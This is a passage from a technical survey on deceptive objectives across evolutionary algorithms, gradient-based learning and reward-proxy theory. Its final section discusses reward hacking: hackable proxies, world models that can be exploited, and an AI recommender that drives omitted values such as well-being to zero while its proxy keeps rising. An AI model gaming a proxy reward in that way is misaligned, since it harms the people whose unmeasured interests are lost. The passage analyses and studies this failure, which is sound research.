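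The same paper determines the average time for the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a single string and replaces it with a mutated copy unless the copy is worse. Leaving a 00 block takes about n² attempts at the left end of the string and about e times as many at the right end, where the mutation must also leave all the finished blocks unchanged. The average over the string is (e − 1)n². A quarter of new blocks start as 00, and half start as 01 or 10, which are equally likely to become 00 or 11. Half of the n/2 blocks therefore pass through 00, for a total of about (e − 1)/4 · n³, or 0.43n³.

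Doerr and Krejca reject Lehre and Nguyen's conclusion that algorithms like UMDA have "inherent limitations" against deception. Their objection is strong because both theorems allow selection ratios μ/λ between 0.014 and about 0.023. Within that range, population size determines whether the running time is exponential in μ or of order n² log n.

The gap formula suggests why a larger population was enough, although this explanation is not a result from either paper. For blocks of width two, the gap in favour of zeros is 1 − 3p. At the starting value of p = 1/2, the gap is −1/2, so the averages favour ones. They favour zeros only when p falls below 1/3. Before the search reaches a block, only drift can lower its probabilities that far. The original failure therefore began with drift, and the averages became misleading only afterwards.

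The 1/3 threshold is only a guide, because UMDA ranks strings and does not weight them by fitness. Strong selection can raise a block's probabilities even when they are much lower than 1/3, while weak selection can briefly lower them even when they are above it. In an example by Doerr and Krejca, a probability of 0.4 falls to 0.395 in one round.

In their experiments, the result depended sharply on population size. They ran UMDA on 300 bits, 100 times at each setting, with λ = 12μ and a limit of 270 million evaluations.

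| Selected strings per round (μ) | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2, 4 and 8 | every run succeeded, using at least about 10 million evaluations |
| 16 to 512 | no run succeeded |
| 1,024 and 2,048 | some runs failed |
| 4,096 | almost every run succeeded |

At the smallest population sizes, a probability stuck at its lower bound can recover after one or two lucky samples. In the middle range, recovery takes too many lucky samples at once, but the population is still too small to prevent drift. Someone who tested UMDA only in this range could conclude that it cannot optimize the function.

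Doerr and Krejca conjecture that their result extends to wider blocks. Blocks of width four or more would be a more demanding test of deception, because their averages favour zeros even at p = 1/2. A large population would prevent drift but not remove this bias. Overcoming it would require selection strong enough to discard almost everything except blocks of all ones.

Lehre and Nguyen had recommended richer models based on experiments with MIMIC, an algorithm that arranges the bits in a chain and samples each one with a probability that depends on the bit before it. Suppose half of the selected strings have 11 in a block and the other half have 00. UMDA records a probability of 1/2 for each bit and so produces mixed blocks half the time, whereas MIMIC can learn that the two bits agree. But the two algorithms performed almost identically with the large populations that Doerr and Krejca used.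 MIMIC had done about as well in the earlier experiments with smaller populations, so its advantage may be that it works with smaller populations.

### Crossing a valley

The Jump function places one obstacle near the end of the search. Eremeev and Topchii (2026), in *Asymptotical Analysis of the (1 + (λ, λ)) GA Escape Time*, define it on n bits with a gap of size k:

- k plus the number of ones, if there are at most n − k ones;
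- n minus the number of ones, if there are more than n − k but fewer than n;
- n + 1, if all the bits are ones.

With n = 10 and k = 3, the score rises to 10 at seven ones, drops to 2 at eight and 1 at nine, then jumps to 11 at ten. The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm climbs to seven ones and then has to flip the three remaining zeros in a single step. In general, this takes on the order of n^k evaluations, as it does for many other mutation-based algorithms.

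The compact genetic algorithm also keeps one probability per bit. In each round it samples two strings and, wherever they differ, shifts its probabilities slightly towards the fitter one. *A Tight Runtime Analysis for the cGA on Jump Functions* (2019) proves that the algorithm solves Jump in O(n log n) evaluations if the step size is suitable and k < (ln n)/20. The algorithm needs at least that order of evaluations on a function that counts ones, so in this range the valley increases the running time by at most a constant factor.

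As with DeceptiveLeadingBlocks, average fitness helps the search. If k is small compared with n, very few random strings fall in the valley, so at every position strings with a one have clearly higher average fitness than strings with a zero. The valley misleads only a search that is already next to it. Larger gaps still take the compact genetic algorithm a long time to cross. Doerr (2019) proved in *The Runtime of the Compact Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* that its running time is at least exponential in k, whatever the step size.

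Crossover can also reduce the time needed to escape a local optimum. Eremeev and Topchii analyse a genetic algorithm that flips many bits at once, then crosses the best result with its parent to undo the harmful changes. With well-chosen settings, it leaves the local optimum in about (n/k)^(k/2) evaluations, up to a factor exponential in k. Probability models do not handle every valley well, as the title of *The Compact Genetic Algorithm Struggles on Cliff Functions* (2022) indicates. On a cliff function, the score rises with the number of ones, drops at a certain point, and then rises again.

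### Accepting worse scores and adding local search

A search on DeceptiveLeadingBlocks can also avoid flipping two bits at once by temporarily accepting a lower score. The Metropolis algorithm changes one random bit at a time and accepts a worse result with a probability that depends on the size of the loss. Going from 00 to 01 lowers the score by only one point, and one more change gives 11, so the algorithm can leave the trap in order n steps instead of n². Wang, Zheng and Doerr proved in *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) that it finds the optimum of the whole function in order n² evaluations.

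They also proved a bound of order n log n for the significance-based compact genetic algorithm, which changes a bit's probability only when its samples give statistically significant evidence. This counters drift, because a bit that has no effect on the score rarely produces such evidence. In their experiments, the Metropolis algorithm was the fastest at reasonable problem sizes, despite its worse asymptotic bound.

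Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026), in *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, extended the function to blocks of any width k, each a trap. They compared three versions of the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm. The Darwinian version scores each new string as it is. The Lamarckian version improves the string by local search and keeps the result. The Baldwinian version keeps the original string but gives it the improved string's score.

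For fixed k, the Darwinian version takes order n^(k+1) iterations, the Lamarckian n^k and the Baldwinian n². To leave a block of k zeros, the Darwinian version must flip all k bits at once, while the Lamarckian version needs to flip only k − 1 because local search flips the last one. Under Baldwinian scoring, all blocks with up to k − 2 ones get the same score, because local search leads each of them back to all zeros. The algorithm can move freely among them until it reaches k − 1 ones, from which local search finds the better solution. Baldwinian scoring turns the deceptive slope into a flat stretch, which a random walk crosses in order n steps for fixed k.

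Local search has a cost of its own. If every step of it requires n evaluations, the authors' analysis gives these bounds:

| Block width | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Baldwinian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n³ | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3 | n⁴ | n⁴ | n⁴ |
| 4 | n⁵ | n⁵ | n⁴ |
| 5 | n⁶ | n⁶ | n⁴ |

The Baldwinian version is now the slowest at width two and has an advantage only at width four and above. Faster local search would help both versions that use it, but could not reduce the Lamarckian version's running time below order n^k.

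### From artificial functions to practice

Theorists choose these functions because they can analyse them, and the resulting bounds may have little bearing on problems of practical size. In an extreme case, the Jump theorem requires k < (ln n)/20, which even the smallest real gap, k = 2, satisfies only for strings of more than 200 quadrillion bits. The algorithm may well match this performance on much shorter strings, but the theorem does not prove it.

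The running times on DeceptiveLeadingBlocks are also closer at ordinary string lengths. At 300 bits, Doerr and Krejca's exact formula gives an average of 11.6 million evaluations for the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm. In their main experiment at that length, UMDA sampled about 61,600 strings per round. If it completes one block per round, it needs about 9 million evaluations. The difference between n³ and n² log n becomes important only on longer strings.

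Running time also measures only how long a search takes to find an exact optimum, so Forrest and Mitchell's complaint about close runners-up applies here too. An exponential running time does not show whether the search gets stuck near the maximum score or far below it. On joined traps of width five, a search that ends at all zeros has failed by this measure, yet its solution scores 80% of the maximum. On DeceptiveLeadingBlocks, a search stuck at an early block has a very low score.

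A proof about a constructed function cannot show how often practical problems resemble it. Lehre and Nguyen describe deception and epistasis as common in real-world problems, but their theorem does not depend on that claim or support it. The order in which DeceptiveLeadingBlocks reveals its blocks is especially artificial, and that order is why the later bits are exposed to drift for so long.

Benito and colleagues also tested their three kinds of evolution on standard graph problems, using populations and crossover. One task was to find a large set of nodes with no connections among them. On the larger graphs of one random type, the Darwinian version found sets of 30.7 nodes on average, the Lamarckian 37.8 and the Baldwinian 42.1, while a specialised solver found 45.6. On another type, the Lamarckian version did slightly better than the Baldwinian, and on a second task, dividing a graph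 to cut as many connections as possible, the two were nearly equal. Each version was allowed 40,000 evaluations, not counting the work done inside local search. In the node-set task, local search only removed conflicting nodes, so the Darwinian version may have scored lower more because it had difficulty finding valid sets than because the signal was deceptive.

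## Gradient-learning theory: what carries over to neural networks and what does not

UMDA's list of one probability per bit is also about the simplest policy in reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability, and policy-gradient methods adjust those probabilities in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Suppose a policy sets bit i to 1 with probability p_i, independently of the other bits, and its reward is the fitness f of the resulting string. The expected reward J is then a weighted average of two cases:

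J = p_i · E[f | bit i is 1] + (1 − p_i) · E[f | bit i is 0].

Because the bits are independent, neither average depends on p_i. Differentiating gives

∂J/∂p_i = E[f | bit i is 1] − E[f | bit i is 0].

When each bit has probability 1/2 of being 1, each component of the policy gradient is the difference between the uniform schema averages with that bit set to 1 and set to 0. If a function's single-bit averages favour the wrong values, its policy gradient therefore points the wrong way at this natural starting point. On Goldberg's three-bit function, the gradient there is (−8, −4, −2), so gradient ascent lowers the probability of a 1 at all three bits.

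When the probabilities move away from 1/2, the averages weight each string by how often the policy now produces it. Grefenstette asked for this correction, but it comes too late to help a policy that starts at 1/2. If all three probabilities equal p, the expected reward is 28(1 − p)³ + 62p(1 − p)² + 30p³. Its slope is 192p² − 80p − 22, which is negative until p reaches about 0.61. A policy that starts with all three probabilities at 0.7 ends at 111. But whenever all three are at or below 1/2, every component of the gradient is negative, so a policy that starts at 1/2 ends at 000.

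Policies that choose the bits in order, and can condition each choice on the earlier ones, behave differently. After a leading 1, the better second bit is 1 (an average of 15, against 7 for a 0), and after 11 the better third bit is 1. Such a policy can learn to finish the string correctly, and a leading 1 is then worth 30 and a leading 0 only 28. Until then, a leading 1 is worth less than a leading 0. If each choice starts at even odds and its log-odds follow the exact gradient in very small steps, the probability of a leading 1 falls to about 2% before it recovers.

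### Exponential time with exact gradients

*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a decision problem in which this kind of detour compounds along a chain. An agent's action in each state determines its reward and its next state. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less, so the agent in effect looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead.

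In the main states of the chain, the correct action gives no immediate reward but leads towards a reward close to 1. The alternatives give about 0.5 immediately. Until the policy in later states has learned to collect the larger reward, the correct action has a lower expected return than the alternatives, so the gradient lowers its probability.

The softmax rule makes this slow. It gives each action a score, then exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum to get probabilities. The gradient for an action's score has the action's current probability as a factor. By the time the correct action becomes the better choice, its probability is tiny, and so is its gradient. Li and colleagues show that the time each state needs is at least roughly the time needed two states earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one state needs 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places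 later need at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

For a problem with |S| states, the resulting lower bound is proportional to

|S|^(2^(c/(1 − γ))),

where c is a positive constant. The learner needs at least this many updates to bring the average value of its policy within 0.07 of the optimum. The theorem assumes exact gradients, a policy that starts with equal probabilities, training that starts equally often from every state, and a sufficiently small step size. Sampling noise and poor coverage of the states are therefore not to blame.

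Earlier results looked more encouraging. Agarwal and colleagues proved that softmax policy gradient eventually finds the best policy in problems of this kind, and Mei and colleagues showed in 2020 that reaching an error of ε takes a number of updates proportional to 1/ε. These results are consistent with the later one because the constant in the 1/ε bound depends on the lowest probability that the correct action has at any point in training, which becomes extremely small in the chain.

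Natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the update, removes this factor. With exact gradients, it needs at most on the order of 1/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, regardless of the number of states. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the practical success of PPO and TRPO, two widely used algorithms based on it. The reward and the set of possible policies are the same for both methods, so the exponential delay comes from how the reward interacts with one update rule. An agent that estimates its gradients from experience would still have to try the correct action to learn its value, and rescaling the update does not make the agent more likely to try a rare action.

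### Fitting a function instead of choosing a string

A policy that produces more strings beginning with 0 must produce fewer beginning with 1, so the low-order terms of the fitness function compete with the high-order terms for the policy's probability. Most neural networks outside reinforcement learning instead predict a value for every input, and a prediction can include all the terms at once.

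Suppose a network sees random three-bit strings with their fitness values and learns to predict the fitness. Let w_S be the true Walsh coefficient for a set S of bits, and let v_S be the corresponding coefficient of the network's current prediction g. If all strings are equally common, the products for two different sets are uncorrelated, so every cross term vanishes from the average squared error:

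E[(f − g)²] = Σ (w_S − v_S)², summed over every set S.

Each coefficient has its own term in the loss, so moving the first bit's coefficient towards its true value of 4 reduces the error without changing how much fitting the triple's coefficient of −8 would reduce it later. The table shows what happens if a model fits the terms of Goldberg's function from the lowest order up.

| Terms fitted so far | Mean squared error | Prediction for 000 | Prediction for 111 |
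|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 155 | 15 | 15 |
| Single bits | 134 | 22 | 8 |
| Pairs | 64 | 36 | 22 |
| Triple | 0 | 28 | 30 |

The model ranks 000 above 111 until the last step, but its error falls at every stage and it never has to unlearn anything. With uniform inputs and squared loss, a correct low-order term cannot conflict with a higher-order one.

This protection comes from the objective, and using a neural network is not enough to obtain it. A network trained as a policy still has to divide its probability among actions, so the policy-gradient results apply to it.

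### Staircases and leaps

Real networks do not store one adjustable number per Walsh coefficient. They compute every term with the same weights, so a term can have room in the loss and still produce almost no gradient. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two functions of three relevant bits hidden among d inputs, each bit being +1 or −1:

z₁z₂z₃ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃.

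Both have degree three, and any linear method (one that fits weights on features fixed in advance) needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either. They are very different for a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights from small batches of examples.

In a neuron with d inputs z_i, each weight w_i has an initial size of about 1/√d. At the start of training, the gradient for w_i is proportional to the average product of the target, z_i and the slope of the neuron's activation function. For the target z₁z₂z₃, expanding that slope around zero gives a leading term for w₁ proportional to w₂w₃, which is about 1/d in size. With 10,000 inputs, this gradient starts at around 0.0001.

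With the longer function, the term z₁ gives w₁ a gradient that does not shrink with d. Once w₁ has grown, the term z₁z₂ gives w₂ a large gradient, because that gradient is proportional to w₁. Once w₁ and w₂ have grown, the term z₁z₂z₃ does the same for w₃.

A function has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. For example, z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₃z₄ has it, but z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ does not, because its second term adds two variables at once. Abbe and colleagues proved that, in a training regime where very wide networks follow a predictable average path, a two-layer network can learn a function from a number of examples proportional to the input dimension d only if the function has this property. In the failing example, the weights for z₂ and z₃ start at zero in this regime, and neither can move until the other is nonzero.

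The property is also nearly sufficient. The exceptions are functions with special symmetries, such as z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄. Swapping z₁ with z₂ and z₃ with z₄ leaves this function unchanged, so every neuron ends up with equal weights on z₁ and z₂. The network then cannot distinguish z₁z₃, which is in the target, from z₂z₃, which isn't. Almost any change to the coefficients breaks this symmetry, and the theorem covers all coefficients except a set of measure zero.

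Goldberg's function has nonzero coefficients for every single bit, pair and triple, so it has the merged-staircase property. It is fully deceptive for a search on schema averages, but it has the structure that a network fits most easily. The low-order terms mislead that search because of their signs, which do not affect the merged-staircase property.

Leap complexity extends the idea to functions with missing steps. A function's leap is the largest number of new variables that any term adds, with the terms ordered to make this number as small as possible. The function z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ adds one variable, then two, then four, so its leap is four. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) conjecture that an ordinary network needs about d^(L − 1) steps to learn a function with leap L, or about d steps if L is 1. Here are the predictions for three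 functions of degree six, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Target | Leap | Examples for fixed-feature (kernel) methods | Steps of SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 6 | at least d⁶ | d⁵ |
| z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 3 | at least d⁶ | d² |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + … + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 1 | at least d⁶ | d |

With 100 inputs, adding the single term z₁z₂z₃ would cut the number of training steps from ten billion to ten thousand. This low-order term shortens training, whereas Bethke added low-order terms to a function to mislead a search.

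The proofs cover only part of the conjecture. One set of results gives lower bounds for learners that use correlational statistical queries, each of which returns, with limited accuracy, the average of the target times a chosen function of the input. On binary inputs, such a learner needs on the order of d^L queries. On Gaussian inputs, where each variable is drawn independently from a bell curve, the proven bound is weaker, at d^(L/2). These bounds apply to gradient descent with noisy averages, but not to SGD on one example at a time.

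Abbe and colleagues proved that a modified form of SGD learns certain functions of Gaussian inputs in about d^(L − 1) steps. The proof covers single products and some nested sums, in which each term contains the one before. They trained the first layer of a two-layer network before the second and repeatedly projected the weights to keep them bounded. In their simulation with unmodified SGD, the loss fell in the predicted stages, but no proof yet covers ordinary training in general. The theory also assumes that the number of relevant variables stays fixed as d grows.

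### Why parity gives no direction

The parity of a set of bits, each written as +1 or −1, is their product. Suppose the target is the parity of an unknown subset of n bits and all inputs are equally common. As in the Tanese functions, the target averages to zero over any schema that leaves a relevant bit free, so all competing schemata that fix fewer than the full set of relevant bits tie. Low-order statistics therefore do not favour a wrong subset over the right one, so parity is uninformative but not deceptive.

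Each query reveals little about the target parity. If a query function has a mean square of 1, the squares of its correlations with all 2^n parities add up to 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation larger than τ. With 50 bits and answers accurate to 0.01, an answer near zero rules out at most 10,000 of about a thousand trillion candidates.

Kearns proved that no learner restricted to statistical queries can learn parities in polynomial time. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this includes gradient descent on the full average loss, given the usual limits on precision. Parities are hard for these learners because they don't know which subset of the bits the parity includes. A learner that knows the parity includes every bit has only one candidate left and needs no queries. Neural networks can learn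 this full parity efficiently from some random initialisations, such as weights of random sign and equal size, though perhaps not from Gaussian ones.

How hard a function is can depend on whether the learner is searching for its maximum or fitting it. Parity is hard to fit but trivial to search, because half of all strings have the maximum value. Goldberg's function is easy to fit but misleads a search that relies on averages.

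### What depth adds

Leap complexity can make a function look easy to learn even when it depends on many variables. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, study functions that combine all d inputs level by level. With eight inputs, the lowest level is x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈, the next is x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈, and the top is the product of all eight. The target is a weighted sum of these levels. Its leap is only two because the pairs in the lowest level already contain every variable.

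A network with about as many layers as the target has levels can learn the pairs first, multiply neighbouring pairs in the next layer, and continue upwards. It tests only products of terms it has already found, which avoids checking exponentially many candidates. Ren and colleagues proved that this works with a network of polynomial size and polynomial amounts of data and computation. Their method trains one layer at a time by coordinate descent, which changes a single weight per step, so the proof does not cover training all layers together.

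Shallow networks fail on these functions for a different reason. The paper proves that a network with a fixed number of layers, smooth activations and suitably bounded weights behaves almost like a polynomial of degree well below √d. Because at least a third of the target's squared weight is on terms of degree √d or more, the root-mean-square error stays at or above 1/4 once d is large enough, however long training lasts. The bound applies to common smooth activations such as tanh and GELU, but its assumptions exclude ReLU.

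### Bad local minima

The searches in the toy problem stopped at local optima. The equivalent for a neural network is a local minimum with a higher loss than the global minimum, often called a spurious local minimum. Whether such minima exist depends on the architecture.

Deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them, have no local minima worse than the global minimum under squared loss. Baldi and Hornik proved this for two layers in 1989, and Kawaguchi extended it to any depth in 2016. Every other point of zero slope is a saddle, where the loss decreases in some direction. These networks have a complicated loss surface but can represent only linear functions, so they cannot represent any of the hard targets above.

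ReLU networks can have spurious minima even when a perfect solution exists. In the usual setting, a fixed "teacher" network generates the data and a "student" network of the same form learns from it. Safran and Shamir found such minima in 2018 for teachers with at least six neurons whose weight vectors are perpendicular and of equal length. They used gradient descent to find candidate points, then a computer-assisted proof to confirm that there was a local minimum nearby.

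Adding neurons to the student does not always remove spurious local minima. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) gives an example with two inputs and a three-neuron teacher whose weight vectors point at 0, 150 and 240 degrees. Any student with three or more neurons has a spurious local minimum if its output weights are positive. With three neurons the minimum is an isolated point, and with more it becomes part of a flat region.

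The existence of a bad minimum does not show how often training ends there. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) found that local minima in two-layer ReLU networks with many Gaussian inputs correspond to points that attract SGD, so training can converge to them. As the student network gets larger, however, more training runs converge to the global minima. This fits the two-input example, since a bad minimum can persist while becoming harder to reach.

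Furman and colleagues showed that removing bad minima need not make learning easy. They studied tree tensor networks, which combine inputs in pairs or small groups through functions that are linear in each argument, such as (x, y) → xy. These trees can represent parity. They proved that if some setting of the weights reproduces the target exactly, every minimum-norm local minimum is global, where minimum-norm means that no weights with a smaller norm compute the same function. If the weights are minimum-norm at the start, gradient descent in infinitely small steps keeps them that way. Without the paper's assumptions, bad minima can return.

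Parity remains hard for these networks to learn, and Furman and colleagues propose that flat saddles are the reason. At a point that represents a half-learned parity of n bits, moving the weights a small distance r can lower the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). For 64 bits and a distance of 0.1, that is a constant times 10⁻³³. A downward path exists, but its slope is far too small to follow in practice. Their theorem describes the loss surface near one point and does not track a full training run.

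No theorem could rule out bad minima for every loss function. *First Order Methods take Exponential Time to Converge to Global Minimizers* (Kesari and Honorio, 2021) constructs functions with exponentially many minima of random depth and proves that any method using only function values and gradients can take exponential time to find the deepest. Finding one minimum does not indicate where a deeper one is, so the training signal is closer to uninformative than deceptive. These functions do not resemble the loss of any particular network.

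### When low-order terms can mislead a network

The argument that terms cannot contradict each other relied on uniform inputs. Suppose the target is y = s₁ − 2s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are each +1 or −1 and agree in 90% of the examples, so their product averages 0.8. If the weights start at zero, the gradient first pushes the weight on s₁ in the direction of the correlation between s₁ and y, which is 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. The true weight is +1, so training starts by moving the learned weight in the wrong direction.

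In this example the error is temporary. With a step size of 0.1 on half the squared error, the weight on s₁ falls to about −0.18 after seven steps, turns positive at the twentieth, and eventually reaches 1. If training stopped after ten steps, the weight would have the wrong sign. In a model that could use only s₁, the weight would settle permanently at −0.6.

Biased inputs can also help. If each bit is independently +1 in 90% of examples, z₁ has a correlation of 0.64 with z₁z₂z₃, compared with zero for uniform inputs. Abbe and colleagues mention work by Daniely and Malach on learning parities with a modified input distribution that creates this kind of correlation.

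Early stopping can also do harm on uniform inputs if someone uses the unfinished model to choose an action. A model that has fitted the single bits and pairs of Goldberg's function has removed more than half of the initial squared error, but it would select 000. On a target with a large leap, a model stopped early may have learned nothing useful. For a single product of D variables, Abbe and colleagues proved that if their first-layer training stops too soon by a factor of a power of log d, a narrow network's error stays close to that of predicting zero everywhere, even with the best possible second-layer weights.

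Limited capacity makes such errors permanent. A model with no triple term will always score 000 highest, however much uniform data it is trained on, and the fixed-depth networks in Ren and colleagues' theorem cannot represent high-degree terms. Networks that are too small may also have bad local minima, as *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025) describes for polynomial activations.

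The protection is weakest when the learner's own choices determine its data. For example, a model of Goldberg's function with a constant, three single-bit terms and three pair terms has seven coefficients, which can fit any seven of the eight strings exactly. If the data contain every string except 111, the model fits them all but predicts 28 − (26 + 22 + 14) = −34 for 111, whose true value is 30. Adding a triple term would not help, because its coefficient could be anything without an example of 111.

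A policy that favours zeros produces this kind of data. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.1, the string 111 appears on average once in a thousand samples, and a learner that picks the string with the highest prediction will keep choosing 000. Squared loss still allows the terms to add up, but the learner again commits to one string and rarely tries the strings that would correct it. With three bits, a few uniformly random trials would soon include 111, but with fifty bits they would almost certainly miss the optimum, so the learner would need some other reason to try it.

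## Theory of proxies: fitting the goal well and still choosing the wrong optimum

Goldberg's three-bit function peaks at 111, but a model of it without the three-way interaction term peaks at 000. Optimising that model instead of the function turns a deceptive objective into a misspecified proxy.

| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True fitness | 28 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
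| Proxy from single bits | 22 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Proxy from single bits and pairs | 36 | 18 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 22 |

The two proxy rows are new, unpublished calculations from Goldberg's eight values. Each proxy is a least-squares fit that weights all eight strings equally, which is equivalent to dropping the Walsh terms it leaves out from the true fitness. The single-bit terms account for 21 of the true fitness's variance of 155 (14%), and the single-bit and pair terms together account for 91 (59%). The proxy with pair terms fits better, with a correlation of 0.77 with the true fitness, but it has the same wrong peak as the single-bit proxy.

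Ending at 000 loses only 2 points out of 30, but the loss is that small only because of Goldberg's particular numbers. The missing triple term is 8 or −8 on every string, so the better proxy is always wrong by exactly 8, and choosing its peak could lose up to 16 points. If the single-bit coefficients were 0.5 each instead of 4, 2 and 1, the proxy would still explain 53% of the variance and still peak at 000, but the true fitness there would be 22.5, against 35.5 at 111. The location of a proxy's peak therefore doesn't determine how much an optimiser loses by going there.

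### When no improvement can backfire

The strictest definition of a safe proxy covers every comparison an optimiser might make. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected total rewards of π under the two functions. If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and raising one can never lower the other. The definition does not single out the best policy, because training may stop anywhere. The truncated proxies are hackable, with 000 and 111 as the offending pair, but so is a proxy that has the right optimum and misorders two mediocre policies.

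In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because cleaning one more rewarded room always makes up for neglecting the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

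The safe case assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also clean a room with some probability, the two-room proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, earns 0.6 from the proxy and is worth 0.6 to the owner. Cleaning the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen every time earns 0.5 from the proxy but is worth 1.5 to the owner, so the proxy gives the worse policy a higher reward.

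Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the available policies include some region in which every action probability can vary slightly, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same expected reward. The proof uses visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these counts, so for each reward function it increases fastest in a fixed direction. If these directions differ for two reward functions, some small change of policy raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. The result still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy are considered, because they also include such a region.

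Useful unhackable proxies exist when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, expected reward can only rise, fall or stay constant, so two non-constant reward functions rank the policies either identically or in reverse. The paper also extends the theory to world models, the learned simulators that some agents plan with. A simulator that ranks two policies in the wrong order is exploitable in the same sense, and this is again essentially unavoidable on large policy sets. For finite sets, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy do not guarantee an unexploitable simulator.

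A hackable proxy may still be harmless in practice. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts comparisons that no training run would encounter. The theorem rules out a blanket guarantee, but it does not estimate how likely or severe the damage is.

### Leaving out part of the goal

Optimising a proxy that omits things people value can cause unlimited damage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that all contribute to a person's utility, and gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between attributes. If the robot's optimisation settles at some state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and spend the freed resources on one the proxy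 includes.

They illustrate this with a content recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality. Suppose these two start at 2 each and the omitted two at about 6.8 each, and the robot shifts resources evenly.

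| Stage | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout optimisation, while true utility peaks and then falls below its starting value. Raising the proxy increases true utility at first because the proxy happens to cover the attributes in shortest supply. Once optimisation has removed that shortage, the two no longer rise together.

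The fall is modest here because no attribute can go below zero in this version of the example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, with any incomplete proxy, utility can fall below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that the feasible states above any given utility form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that states far enough away in any direction are impossible or undesirable. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns tend to produce the first condition, but the second depends on how bad the omitted attribute can get.

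The remedy is to keep changing the proxy. A person should target the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources, and revise the list before the robot has moved far. In the recommender example, the person should target revenue and quality until all four attributes are equal, and then stop. The guarantee assumes that the robot wastes no resources, and that the person can see every attribute and knows its current value. A designer who overlooked an attribute could not see it or know its value.

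### What selection does to a good correlation

The pattern in the recommender is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. Whether it holds depends partly on the distribution of the measurement errors.

In an invented population of a million candidates, true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy equals true quality, except that it is 10 points too high for one candidate in a thousand, chosen at random. The proxy's mean squared error is only a tenth of the variance in quality, and its correlation with quality is 0.95.

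| Share selected by proxy score | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true quality | 1.74 | 2.43 | 0 | 1.75 |

Stricter selection helps at first. But the top 0.1% consists entirely of the thousand candidates with errors, so its average quality is no better than that of a random draw. Selecting even more strictly helps again, because the remaining candidates all have the same error and their scores differ only because of quality. If the errors had no upper limit and very large ones were not too rare, stricter selection could keep favoring larger errors instead of higher quality.

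In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study how the correlation between measure and goal changes among the highest-scoring candidates. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. Which form applies depends on how quickly large errors become rare, known as the tail of the error distribution. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the results as showing that optimisation remains useful if extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error.

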